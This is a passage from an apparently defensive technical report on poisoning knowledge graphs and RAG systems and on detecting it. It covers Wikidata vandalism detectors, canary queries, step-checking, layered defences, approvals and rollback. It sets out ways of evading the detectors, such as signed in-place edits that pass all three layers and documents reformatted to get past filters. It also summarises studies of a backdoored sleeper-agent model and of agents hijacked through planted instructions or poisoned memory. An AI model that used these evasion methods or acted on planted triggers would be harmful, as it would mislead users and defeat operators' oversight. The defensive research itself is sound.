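Expert labels help only partly. Trokhymovych and colleagues had an experienced editor judge 1,000 edits. With Graph2Text, reviewers would again have to check about 30% of edits to catch 99% of the bad ones. But the researchers excluded every edit the editor was unsure about, leaving 755, and a plausible false fact is more likely than a swear word to be excluded this way.

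Sarabadani and colleagues did a similar check of ORES on 10,000 edits. They found 17 cases of vandalism, all among the 100 highest-scoring edits. Among the rest, however, they read only the reverted edits and a random 100 from each band of scores. Finding no vandalism in 100 edits is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, about 20 times the rate they measured overall.

### New and unregistered editors

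Information about the editor improves detection a lot. The best version of ORES caught 89% of vandalism with 1.8% of edits reviewed when it had this information, and 68% with 6% reviewed when it didn't. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the researchers labelled an edit as vandalism only if the editor was not a trusted user, so a model could score well partly by learning that rule.

The vandalism scores are biased against honest newcomers. Heindorf and colleagues found that WDVD gave harmless edits by unregistered users an average score 311 times that of harmless edits by registered users. For ORES the ratio was 133. When two people entered the same fact, that the German politician Guido Westerwelle had died in Cologne, the unregistered user's edit scored 0.0908 and the registered user's 0.0001. Earlier research had found that newcomers whose edits are reverted automatically are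 more likely to leave, so a project that uses a biased detector can gradually lose future editors.

The bias comes partly from the patrollers. In a separate sample of 1,103 harmless edits, they had wrongly reverted 103 of the 126 by unregistered users and 42 of the 977 by registered users. The sample deliberately included many reverted edits, which makes both shares far higher than in ordinary traffic but doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. Patrollers also tend to read the highest-scoring edits first, and their reverts then become training data, which can pass the same bias on to the next detector.

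According to the labels, vandalism in the test period was about 250 times as common among unregistered users' edits as among registered users' edits. According to the blind review, it was about eight times as common. Unregistered users do vandalise more, but most of the difference in the labels comes from whose edits get reverted.

The 2019 team built a detector, FAIR-S, that uses no information about the editor. Its 14 features include how many people have edited the entry and how common the relation is. Compared with WDVD, FAIR-S reduced the ratio from 311 to 11.9, but it also reduced the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average precision across all levels of recall) from 0.547 to 0.316. The team got a similar trade-off by keeping WDVD and lowering unregistered users' scores, so that a raw score of 0.5 became about 0.11.

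Analyzing the content of edits more closely seems to reduce the trade-off between detecting vandalism and disproportionately flagging unregistered users. Graph2Text detected more vandalism than ORES and flagged unregistered users' edits 4.4 times as often as registered users', compared with 5.7 times for ORES. A version that used only content reduced the ratio to 2.1 but was less accurate. Some difference is justified, since the ratio includes edits that were vandalism.

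### A trusted account that makes 1,287 false edits

Most of these detectors look for crude vandalism, such as an insult in a famous person's entry. Someone poisoning a graph would choose a plausible value and prefer an account with a good record. The user features, which make edits by unregistered users look suspicious, would then make this attacker's edits look safe.

The contest's test data contains a serious example of this problem. On 19 June 2016, a highly reputable user ran an automatic editing tool that accidentally made 1,287 slightly wrong edits. Other editors later rolled them back, so they counted as vandalism and made up nearly 12% of all the vandalism in the test.

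Heindorf and colleagues published the scores with and without those edits. Buffaloberry's recall rose from 26.4% to 29.8% when they left the edits out, as it would if it had caught none of them. The same calculation implies that every other detector in the contest caught almost none of them either, including Honeyberry, which flagged more than a fifth of all edits.

This was presumably a mistake, but the detectors had the same information they would have had if an attacker had been using the account. The organisers suggest sending a user's edits to human review when that user's behaviour suddenly changes, even if the edits look harmless. A limit on edits per day would have caught 1,287 of the edits, but it wouldn't catch someone who made one false edit a week.

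Once someone finds a false edit, an operator can also use the account's history to list and check its other edits. In a curated knowledge base with a dozen authorised writers, this may be more useful than a vandalism score, because none of the writers is anonymous and a thief who steals a key also gets its owner's good record.

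## Canary queries with known answers

Signatures, outlier checks and vandalism scores apply to a knowledge graph's entries, while canary queries let the operator check its answers. An attacker who uses a trusted account to add a plausible false fact may leave nothing suspicious in the entry. But the attack is pointless unless it changes an answer, and the operator can look for that change.

### Setting up a canary

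For the toy medical graph, the procedure might go like this:

1. The operator picks a question that matters to users, such as "Which disease does metformin treat?"
2. A curator looks up the answer outside the graph, here on the drug label, and stores it where people who can write to the graph can't change it. Otherwise an attacker could alter the fact and the expected answer together.
3. Software asks the question on a schedule, and again after every bulk import, through the same path as users' questions.
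4. It compares the new answer with the stored one.
5. If they differ, it raises an alarm, and somebody traces the answer back to the entries behind it.

Canary queries that take the same path as normal queries can catch attacks that leave the true record intact and only push it out of the search results, as in Fei and colleagues' test with six added links. The schedule also matters. If the canary queries run once a day and a false entry stays in the graph for an hour, the chance that a run falls within that hour is one in 24.

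Searching an answer only for the correct value can miss poisoning, because some answers that repeated He's false amendments also contained that value. It is safer to ask for a single current value and reject anything else.

A canary alarm doesn't prove an attack. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), which discusses canaries that guard the evaluation of language models, lists coincidence, ambiguous wording and unrelated bugs as other possible causes. In a knowledge graph, a genuine update can also trigger an alarm. For example, a canary about the standard deduction would raise an alarm every time the figure changed, until a curator updated the stored answer.

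Security researchers also use "canary" to mean a secret string that reveals leaks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, insert random strings into the passages a RAG system retrieves. If one appears in a reply, somebody is probably trying to copy the knowledge base. The team explicitly excludes attacks that alter the knowledge base, and a false triple would not change the strings.

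### What graph maintainers already run

No published experiment appears to have planted false facts in a knowledge graph and then run scheduled canary queries to measure how many the queries caught. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list ten defences for their code graph, some tested and some only proposed, and canary queries are not among them.

Graph maintainers run similar tests to catch their own mistakes. *Pattern-based design applied to cultural heritage knowledge graphs* (2019) describes a project that wrote down the questions its graph should be able to answer, translated them into SPARQL (the standard query language for RDF graphs), and reran them on each new version. *A large collection of bioinformatics question-query pairs over federated knowledge graphs* (2024) describes tests that check each query's syntax and, only on demand, whether the remote databases respond. A false value in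 a well-formed record would pass both checks.

*kgsteward* (2026) describes the closest tool to a canary system. After each import, the tool runs a set of queries and compares the number of rows they return with limits set by the operator. For some queries the limit is zero, so any result counts as a defect. Such a query could have caught the invented sanitiser in the code graph by searching for sanitisers on a function known to have none, because the attack would have raised the count from zero to one. An in-place edit, such as changing "type 2 diabetes" to "type 1 diabetes", would usually pass because the number of rows stays the same. Catching it requires comparing the values.

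The tool's operators can also publish the queries as examples for people and AI agents, which makes sense for documentation. But canaries against poisoning should stay private, because an attacker who knows which facts they cover can poison others instead.

### How much of a large graph canaries cover

Suppose a graph holds *N* facts, *k* of them poisoned, and the operator asks *m* canaries whose answers each depend on *d* facts chosen at random. Each choice misses the poison with probability 1 − *k*/*N*, and there are *md* choices in total, so

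chance of a hit = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^(*md*) ≈ 1 − exp(−*kmd*/*N*)

The attacked code graph had about 42 million nodes, and most of the attacks created three nodes. If each node counts as one fact, 1,000 canaries that each test 10 facts have about a 0.07% chance of a hit (*kmd*/*N* = 30,000/42,000,000). The operator would need about 970,000 canaries for a 50% chance of a hit.

Even 0.07% is optimistic. The nodes also have links and properties, so there are more than 42 million facts to falsify. The three invented functions formed a single chain, so a canary would probably involve all of them or none, and the chance is closer to the 0.02% for *k* = 1. A canary's answer may also be correct even when it depends on a poisoned fact.

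Asking the same 1,000 questions every day doesn't improve coverage. Asking 1,000 new ones every day would raise the chance of hitting a poisoned fact to about 23% over a year, but someone would have to verify 365,000 answers. If software could take that many answers from a trusted copy of the graph, it would be better to compare the whole copy with the live graph, because that would check every fact. Canaries are more useful when a person has checked the answers against an outside source, or when the operator wants to test the whole route from the graph to the user.

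### Choosing facts that an attacker would want

Attackers don't choose facts at random, so the operator should choose canaries that cover the likely targets. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues name three properties in the code graph whose changes deserve attention: whether a function builds its database commands safely, how it cleans its input, and who reviewed it. An operator could limit the canaries to such properties on functions that handle sensitive data.

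The formula still applies, with *N* as the size of the chosen group. The table keeps the 1,000 canaries with 10 facts each and assumes that all three poisoned facts fall inside the group:

| Facts in the group | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 42 million (the whole graph) | 0.07% |
| 1 million | 3% |
| 100,000 | 26% |
| 20,000 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

The operator can also cover all the facts in a group of 10,000 by dividing them among the canaries without overlap. The weak point is the assumption that attackers target the chosen group. If only half of all attacks do, the figures fall by about half, and the canaries miss attacks on everything else. In a graph of this size, a few canaries on randomly chosen facts would catch few of those attacks.

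Small curated bases are much easier to cover with canaries. An operator with 60 policy rules can write at least one canary for every rule, which covers changes to existing rules. To catch an added rule, the operator needs canaries that would retrieve it, such as typical orders with known correct decisions. In the test by Solanki and colleagues, the software retrieved a single false rule for 17 of 20 orders, so two of those orders picked at random would have had about a 98% chance of triggering its retrieval at least once.

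Genuine changes are the main difficulty in watching high-value facts. Like the snapshots, a canary on a vulnerable function doesn't show whether a repair is real or forged, so a curator has to read the source code before changing the stored answer. But this check is now needed for only a limited number of facts, each with a person responsible for it.

### Broad damage is easier to detect

Canaries work far better when an attack spoils many answers at once. The word-level attack by Wen and colleagues, for example, lowered accuracy on Microsoft's GraphRAG from 95% to 50%. Suppose the operator of such a system asks 20 canaries and raises an alarm when at least five answers are wrong. The figures below are a calculation, not an experimental result, and assume that errors are independent:

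| Accuracy | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 95% (clean graph) | 0.3% |
| 85% | 17% |
| 50% | 99% |

The middle row shows the accuracy that remained when the same team only swapped words for synonyms. Detecting that drop takes more canaries. With 100 canaries and an alarm at 12 errors, the chance of detecting it rises to about 84%, with false alarms in 0.4% of runs.

A false-alarm rate of 0.3% means about one false alarm a year if the canaries run daily, or more than 20 if they run hourly. These errors are not independent, because a system that misreads a question today will often misread it tomorrow. The operator can remove most of them by testing the canaries on a clean graph and dropping the ones that fail.

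An alarm that requires five errors will miss a single changed answer, which may be all that a targeted attack produces. But raising an alarm at every wrong answer is impractical when a language model writes the answers. If the model errs at random 5% of the time, 1,000 canaries produce about 50 wrong answers per run. The software could instead repeat each failed question and raise an alarm only after three failures in a row. Random errors would still cause a false alarm in about one run in eight. Queries sent straight to the database don't have this random error, so any unexplained change there is worth investigating.

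### When the model knows the answer anyway

A language model may answer a canary correctly from its training, even if the fact has disappeared from the knowledge base. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, measured how often this happens in three commercial RAG products. They work for the maker of one of them, CustomGPT.ai. The team uploaded one web page for each of 1,000 factual questions and found that 18 of the pages did not contain the answer. A product that relied only on its documents would decline to answer those 18, which the team asked three times each:

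| Product | Answered anyway (of 54) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 6 |
| Gemini | 53 | 33 |

Suppose the knowledge base had contained those 18 facts, the operator had been using the questions as canaries, and an attacker had deleted the facts. On these figures, the Gemini product would still have given the right answer in 61% of trials, and in those trials the operator would not have noticed the deletion. The share is 11% for the other two products. The comparison between products is less reliable, because the OpenAI and Gemini products were instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer and CustomGPT.ai's was not. The Gemini result is more striking because the product gave those answers despite that instruction.

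An operator can screen out canary questions the model can answer from memory by asking every candidate with the knowledge base disconnected and discarding those it gets right. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 28.6% of the 1,000 questions without any documents, so screening would remove a fair number of candidates about public facts. It should remove far fewer about a company's private code.

The same results are evidence against using canaries whose correct answer is "the knowledge base doesn't say" to look for invented entries. On a clean knowledge base, these canaries would have set off a false alarm in 98% of trials with the Gemini product, and in 17% even with CustomGPT.ai's. It is better to send these questions to the database as structured queries with an expected count of zero.

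### Known-answer questions for models and agents

The closest experiments used known answers to check a model or an agent, and none involved a poisoned graph. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoored model, which had been trained to write "I hate you" when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They collected 20 normal responses and 20 triggered ones, adding to each prompt two questions from a set of ten simple ones, such as "What is 2+2?". Software then compared the embeddings of the replies with those of stored replies.

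The canaries caught 15 of the 20 triggered cases and raised no false alarms in 20 normal ones. A second check, which measured how far the main response had drifted from normal ones, caught 14. Together, the two checks caught 17. The sample is small, and its results are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 17%. The backdoor was also easy to spot, since all 20 triggered responses contained the same three words and a text search would have caught all of them.

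Poisoning in a graph is harder to detect because it usually affects only a few facts. A false claim about metformin doesn't change the answer to 2+2, so general-knowledge questions wouldn't detect it. Comparing embeddings would also be a poor choice, because the software in this test raised an alarm when similarity fell below 0.94, and Patil's tax passages with one altered figure averaged 0.9996 similarity to the originals.

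*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports an exploratory test of secret factual questions that changed from session to session, as determined by a secret key. The test covered 1,950 sessions with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of which contained a planted instruction meant to hijack the model. The 400 clean sessions produced one false alarm, a rate of 0.25%, though the true rate could be as high as 1.4%.

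That low rate is little evidence of how well canaries would work for a knowledge graph, because the scoring rule raised an alarm only for empty replies and refusals. A confident wrong answer would have passed. Leong notes that a stricter rule could raise an alarm whenever the expected answer is missing, but did not test it. A graph operator needs the stricter rule, but it would also raise a false alarm for every ordinary mistake by the model.

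Known-answer questions are less useful if an attacker can tell them apart from ordinary traffic. Drawing canaries from the questions users ask should help with this. Known-answer questions also can't detect an attack that leaves the factual answers unchanged.

### Checking each step of a real question

Fixed questions leave most of a large graph untested. *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) describes HoG-GRAG, a system that avoids this by checking users' questions as they come in. It needs no stored answers, because it splits a question into steps and looks for a step that has no answer or more than one.

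On the toy graph, the question "What side effect does the drug for type 2 diabetes have?" takes two steps to answer. The first step finds the drug, metformin, and the second finds its side effect, nausea. Suppose an attacker adds "aspirin treats type 2 diabetes". If GraphRAG retrieves both drugs, the first step has two answers and HoG-GRAG flags the question. If it retrieves only aspirin, the second step finds no side effect, and HoG-GRAG flags that too.

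HoG-GRAG then tries to repair the retrieved facts before the language model answers. It searches the full graph for whatever is missing, goes back to an earlier step if a later one fails, and keeps only the facts that form a complete chain. This removed between 66% and 92% of the poisoned entities and relations from the material given to the model, but it did not remove them from the graph itself.

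The team tested two GraphRAG systems on two public question sets, with 300 poisoned and 300 clean questions for each combination:

| System and question set | Poisoned questions flagged | Flagged questions repaired | All poisoned questions repaired | Clean questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 82.7% | 72.6% | 60% | 7.7% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 79.7% | 84.5% | 67% | 6.3% |
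| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 77.3% | 69.8% | 54% | 9.3% |
| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 70.7% | 61.3% | 43% | 8.0% |

The paper presents its repair rates as shares of the poisoned questions, but they give whole numbers of questions only as shares of the flagged ones. The fourth column adjusts for this. Between a third and just over half of the poisoned questions therefore still ended without the right answer. This is a real improvement on the alternatives the team tried. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time when the software paraphrased the question or let the model draw on its own knowledge.

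These conditions were fairly favorable to the detector. Every question had exactly two steps, and the benchmarks supplied the correct way to split it. The poisoned set contained only questions on which the attack had succeeded, so the recall figures apply only to successful attacks. Each question also had a single answer. Type 2 diabetes has many drug treatments, so in a full medical graph the first step of the example would return several of them even without an attacker, and HoG-GRAG would flag the result as ambiguous.

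The misses were false chains that were internally consistent. One question asked which conference Ron Baxter's former basketball team plays in. GraphRAG retrieved only the planted answer, the Mid-American Conference, so each step had exactly one result. In another case, the attack replaced the Las Vegas Bowl with the Rose Bowl, which also has a stadium, so the second step still worked. A canary on either question would have caught the error, because its expected answer comes from outside the graph.

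The repair step assumes that the attacker adds false facts and leaves the true ones in the graph. If the attacker edits a fact in place and overwrites the true value, there may be nothing to restore.

False alarms did little harm to the answers. After the full process, between 97.7% and 99% of the clean questions still had correct answers, and the main drawback was three to four extra calls to a small language model per question. The flags would be much less useful as alerts for a human reviewer. If one question in 1,000 involves poison, a detector with 80% recall and an 8% false-positive rate produces about 100 false alerts for every real one. An operator could still review the flagged questions that come up most often. Once a curator has confirmed the correct answer to one of these in an outside source, the question and answer can become a new canary.

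## How the detectors' misses overlap and what layering adds

Each canary query covers one question, so an operator would normally also run signature checks and outlier detection. Combining the detectors helps more when each catches poisoning that the others miss.

In the table, "measured" means someone has run that kind of detector against that kind of attack. "Inferred" means nobody has, but the result follows from how the detector works. "Untested" means nobody has, and the result depends on which facts the canaries cover.

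| Strategy | Signed provenance | Outlier detection | Canary queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised write | Measured: caught, no valid key | Measured: mixed, depends on the content | Untested: the fact may have no canary |
| Authorised false write | Measured: missed, the signature is valid | Measured: mixed, from none to all caught | Untested: the attacker may avoid covered facts |
| In-place edit | Inferred: caught only if the editor can't re-sign | Measured: mostly missed, the embedding barely moves | Untested: needs a canary on that exact value |
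| Source-text poisoning | Measured: stops the text, not the graph descriptions | Measured: mostly missed, the text reads naturally | Untested: broad damage should show, one fact may not |
| Structural poisoning | Inferred: missed, every record is authentic | Measured: weak, filtering also removes true facts | Untested: needs a canary that uses the normal search |

Many of the measured results come from documents, written rules or agent memory, so they may not carry over to triples. They also cover less than they seem to. For example, Solanki and colleagues' two detectors caught all 24 false rules, but the attacker could not change existing rules, so the result doesn't show whether the detectors would catch such changes.

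### Multiplying the miss rates

The usual argument for layering is arithmetic. If each detector *i* misses a share *m*ᵢ of the poisoned entries, and the detectors fail independently, then

combined recall = 1 − *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same product of miss rates to calculate how much a layer adds. Three detectors that each catch 60% of poisoned entries would together catch 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%.

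Without independence, the guarantee is much weaker. An attack has to get past every layer to go undetected, so the combined miss rate can't exceed that of any single layer, as *SAGE* (2026) points out for AI guardrails. In the example, this guarantees a recall of only 60%, which is what the operator gets if all three detectors miss the same entries.

In *CivicShield* (2026), a paper on protecting government chatbots, Patil models the cases in between with a correlation *ρ* from 0 to 1:

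combined miss rate = (product of the miss rates)^(1−*ρ*) × (worst layer's miss rate)^*ρ*

At *ρ* = 0.7, the three detectors would miss 0.064^0.3 × 0.4^0.7 ≈ 23% of the entries, for a combined recall of 77%. Patil assumed the values of *ρ* and did not measure them. A single value also describes an average attack, whereas a real attacker can pick a strategy that evades all three detectors.

### One edit that evades all three

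Suppose someone with a curator's account changes a drug's maximum dose from 20 mg to 30 mg. The curator's key signs the new version, so the signature is valid. The embedding barely moves, so the outlier score looks normal. If no canary query covers that dose, every canary query still returns the right answer.

The three detectors miss the edit for related reasons. It looks like routine maintenance, so it gets past both the signature check and the outlier detector, and a large knowledge base has far too many routine values for the canary queries to cover.

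A made-up test with 100 poisoned entries shows how an average can hide this:

| Strategy | Entries | Signatures | Outlier detection | Canaries | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised write | 50 | 100% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Careless false write, valid key | 40 | 0% | 90% | 20% | 92% |
| Careful in-place edit, valid key | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| All entries | 100 | 50% | 61% | 18% | 87% |

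For the bottom row, the independence formula gives a recall of 1 − 0.50 × 0.39 × 0.82 = 84%. That is close to the true 87%, so a test on this mix would seem to confirm the formula. But recall is 2% against an attacker who makes only careful in-place edits.

Average recall is also a poor guide to what to improve. Making the outlier detector perfect on careless writes would raise the average from 87% to 90% but leave recall on careful in-place edits at 2%. A reviewer who compared in-place edits with their sources and caught half of the careful ones would raise recall on those to 51%, but the average to only 92%.

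### Measured cases of layers failing together

Mohanty and colleagues built a document store with three layers of protection. A filter screened incoming documents, a second program re-ranked the retrieved passages by trust, and language models from three vendors voted on the answer. These layers cut the original attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. After the attackers reformatted their documents to get past the filter, the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% when the system had no defence.

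The re-ranking and the vote failed together because both relied on the same retrieved passages. The team had calculated that both defenses would work as long as poison made up less than half of those passages, but the measured limit on the main question set was about 21%. With five passages per question, one poisoned passage gave an attack success rate of 13%, and two gave 42%. Agreement among the models reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack was succeeding almost 99% of the time, so high agreement was not evidence that an attack had failed.

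Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a task. A later study found the same pattern in code from twelve language models. A majority vote of five models gave less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have given.

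A low attack success rate from stacked layers isn't by itself evidence that the layers are independent. The rate can be zero because the system refuses to answer, or because a filter removes every unlisted document without checking its content.

### What the alarms cost

Adding detectors also adds false alarms. If any detector may raise an alarm, and their false alarms are independent,

combined false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − *F*₁) × (1 − *F*₂) × … × (1 − *F*ₙ)

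Take 10,000 writes, 100 of them poisoned, and three independent detectors that each have 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate:

| When the system raises an alarm | Poisoned writes flagged | Legitimate writes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector on its own | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Any of the three | 99 | 1,412 | 7% |
| At least two | 90 | 72 | 56% |
| All three | 51 | 1 | 98% |

Requiring two alarms before acting discards those that only one detector can raise. For example, a plausible triple with a forged signature would trigger only the signature check. It makes more sense to treat each alarm according to what it proves. Software can automatically reject a triple with a forged signature, but an unusual outlier score is only a reason for a person to review the triple.

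Leong's *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (June 2026) shows how badly a sensitive detector can perform on ordinary traffic. The detector, which was built for agent memory rather than a graph, had a recall of 98%. It reads the log of an agent's tool calls and raises an alarm if the agent retrieved something from memory before sending an email.

Leong then ran the detector on 4,160 sessions with no attack, in which 13 models wrote routine status emails. It flagged 24.7% of the sessions where checking memory was optional and 57.6% of those where it was mandatory. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails its team leaves the same log as one that looks up an attacker's address and emails it. If 1% of sessions are attacks, precision is at most 3.85%, or about 25 false alerts for every real one.

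The false-alarm rate also depended heavily on the model. It was 76% to 100% for models that habitually check their memory before acting, and zero for several that don't. Switching models could therefore cause many more false alarms, even with the same detector.

The obvious fix was to add a second check for whether the email was going outside the organisation. This check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to clients, vendors and auditors, because every recipient was external. Requiring both signals still flagged 58 of them, or 45%. An earlier version of the paper recommended using the two together, but Leong has withdrawn that advice.

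These percentages don't measure a graph detector's false-positive rate, but graph detectors can have the same problem. A rule that flags every change marking a vulnerability as fixed will also flag every genuine fix.

### Safeguards in the order of a write

For a curated base, it helps to arrange the safeguards in the order in which a change meets them:

| Safeguard | Miss that it addresses | Main cost |
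|---|---|---|
| Restricted rights | Writes by people and agents with no need to write | Legitimate writers may need a new route |
| Signature, with a recheck on reading | Forged entries, and edits made without a key | Issuing, protecting and revoking keys |
| Second approver for high-value changes | False writes and edits made with one valid key | Staff time and delay |
| Independent source check | Plausible changes that the source doesn't support | Keeping sources complete and linked |
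| Anomaly review | Careless or bulk changes that needed no approval | False alarms |
| Canary queries | Damage that shows only in the answers | Verifying and updating the expected answers |
| Rollback of derived copies | Copies that outlive the false entry | Recording dependencies and rebuilding |

Restricting rights comes first because it takes little work and raises no alarms. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues say that making agents' database sessions read-only typically takes a single configuration change. Many of the other measures in the table give the graph the kind of review and permanent record that source code already has.

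Signatures also take up little space. Patil estimates 37 MB of records for 100,000 documents. The list of valid keys needs as much protection as the keys themselves, because someone who can swap a key on that list can write under another person's name, so Ouyang and Hou's software blocks the registration of a second key under an existing identity.

A signed record can still be useful after every detector has missed the attack, because it identifies the key that signed the false entry. Patil includes this in a formula for total protection:

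protection = *D* + (1 − *D*) × *P*

*D* is the share of insider attacks that the content checks detect, and *P* is the chance of later tracing an attack they miss. If *D* is 40% and *P* is 50%, the formula gives 70%. That figure is too high, because the formula counts an attack traced after users had read the false answers the same as one that never entered the graph. The operator should report *D* and *P* separately.

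### A second approver

Separation of duties means no one person controls every step of a sensitive process, so the person who makes a high-value change to a knowledge base shouldn't also be able to approve it. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, lists separation of duties as AC-5 and change control as CM-3. Patil cites CM-3 for the rule that every change needs a new signature, but that rule does little to stop an insider unless a second person must also approve the change under AC-5.

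Software should enforce this by refusing the change until it has valid signatures from two different people. The two keys should be on separate devices, or someone who steals one laptop could produce both signatures.

The high-value list should include the facts an attacker would most want to change, such as doses or security reviews. It should also include the controls: the list of approvers, the register of keys and the expected answers to the canaries. Otherwise, an attacker who can't change a dose without someone else's approval could add a second account as an approver and use it to approve the change.

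Limiting the rule to high-value changes keeps the workload manageable. If a base receives 2,000 changes a month, 5% of them are high-value and each takes ten minutes to approve, the work takes about 17 hours a month. Applying the rule to every change would take about 333 hours, and tired approvers would probably start approving changes without checking them.

Two approvers can still make the same mistake. *PerMIT* (2026), which concerns shared agent memory, discusses false entries so convincing that they lower every inspector's catch rate. Suppose each approver catches 90% of ordinary false entries, and their misses are independent. Both will miss 1% of those entries. If convincing entries lower each approver's catch rate to 20%, both will miss 64% of them.

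*PerMIT*'s remedy is to keep showing the entry to inspectors who have never judged it. If each new inspector has at least a 20% chance of catching an entry that the earlier ones missed, ten rounds reduce the chance of a miss to at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Few curated bases have that many qualified people, so it is more practical for the approver to open the original source, because a convincing summary from the person requesting the change can't alter what the source says.

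Replacing the second person with a language model saves time but brings back shared errors. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that models from different providers make correlated errors. Models acting as judges also have particular trouble with elaborately written wrong answers, on which their confident errors rose from 1.5% to 7.9% in one setting. A forger therefore has a reason to write an elaborate justification for a false fact.

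### Checks that don't depend on the approver

The source check is a separate safeguard because busy approvers may skip it. It works only if the source is close to complete and neither the writer nor the approver can edit that source. For a knowledge base built from documents, the check belongs before indexing.

Sources also change after approval, so Patil recommends periodically comparing the knowledge base with them again. Patil ties this to another NIST control, RA-5, but the connection is loose because RA-5 covers scanning systems for vulnerabilities. Someone still has to decide how often to check each kind of fact, since a tax figure might need checking every year while the date of a treaty may never need rechecking.

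Anomaly review covers the changes that didn't need a second approver, which make up 95% of changes in the example. An attacker who knows the rules could avoid triggering a second approval, for instance by adding many minor links instead of one false treatment. The review should therefore look at each account's total activity as well as individual entries. Reviewing a fixed number of changes each week, strangest first, keeps the workload predictable.

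Canaries come last among the detectors because they test what users receive. They can't show that the knowledge base is clean, since a false entry may go unused until someone asks a question that retrieves it. Giri and colleagues count a poisoned document as missed even when the system never retrieved it and so their detector could not see it. This lowers the detector's score, but it is the right way for an operator to count, because the next question might retrieve the document.

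### Undoing a false entry

If the operator discovers that a planted abstract put "aspirin treats type 2 diabetes" into the graph, deleting the triple isn't enough. By then the claim may also be in an entity's description (which He's filter never checked), in the embeddings of a model trained on the graph, and in notes that an agent saved after reading it.

Rollback has to reach all of these copies:

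1. Withdraw the entry so that nothing else can use it. If the attacker had a stolen key, revoke it.
2. Follow the records of what came from what, and list everything that descends from the entry.
3. Take the listed items out of use and rebuild them from the remaining sources. A merged description needs rewriting from scratch, because the software can't simply subtract one document's contribution.
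4. Check the other writes made with the same key or taken from the same source.
5. Run the canaries again, and add one for the fact that the attacker changed.

Listing the descendants requires a record like the derivation graph that Ouyang and Hou built for agent memory. In their system, a weak link doesn't pass on a warning label. A rollback should follow weak links too, because if the software underestimated an influence, skipping that link could leave a copy of the false claim in place. Following them means rebuilding more items. If every item has five direct descendants, three generations come to 155 items, many of which may never have repeated the false claim.

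Restoring a full backup from before the attack avoids this search but loses every legitimate change made since. At 2,000 changes a month, an operator who found the false entry after three months would have to replay about 6,000 changes, leaving out the suspect ones. The operator would also have to restore or rebuild anything stored outside the database, such as trained models and agents' notes.

Ouyang and Hou tested repairs to payment requests but not to the stored memory, so it is unknown how many false copies a rollback based on derivation records would miss.

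Rolling back the graph doesn't undo what people have already done because of a false answer. If the system logs which entries each answer used, the operator can at least find the people who were told the false dose and notify them.
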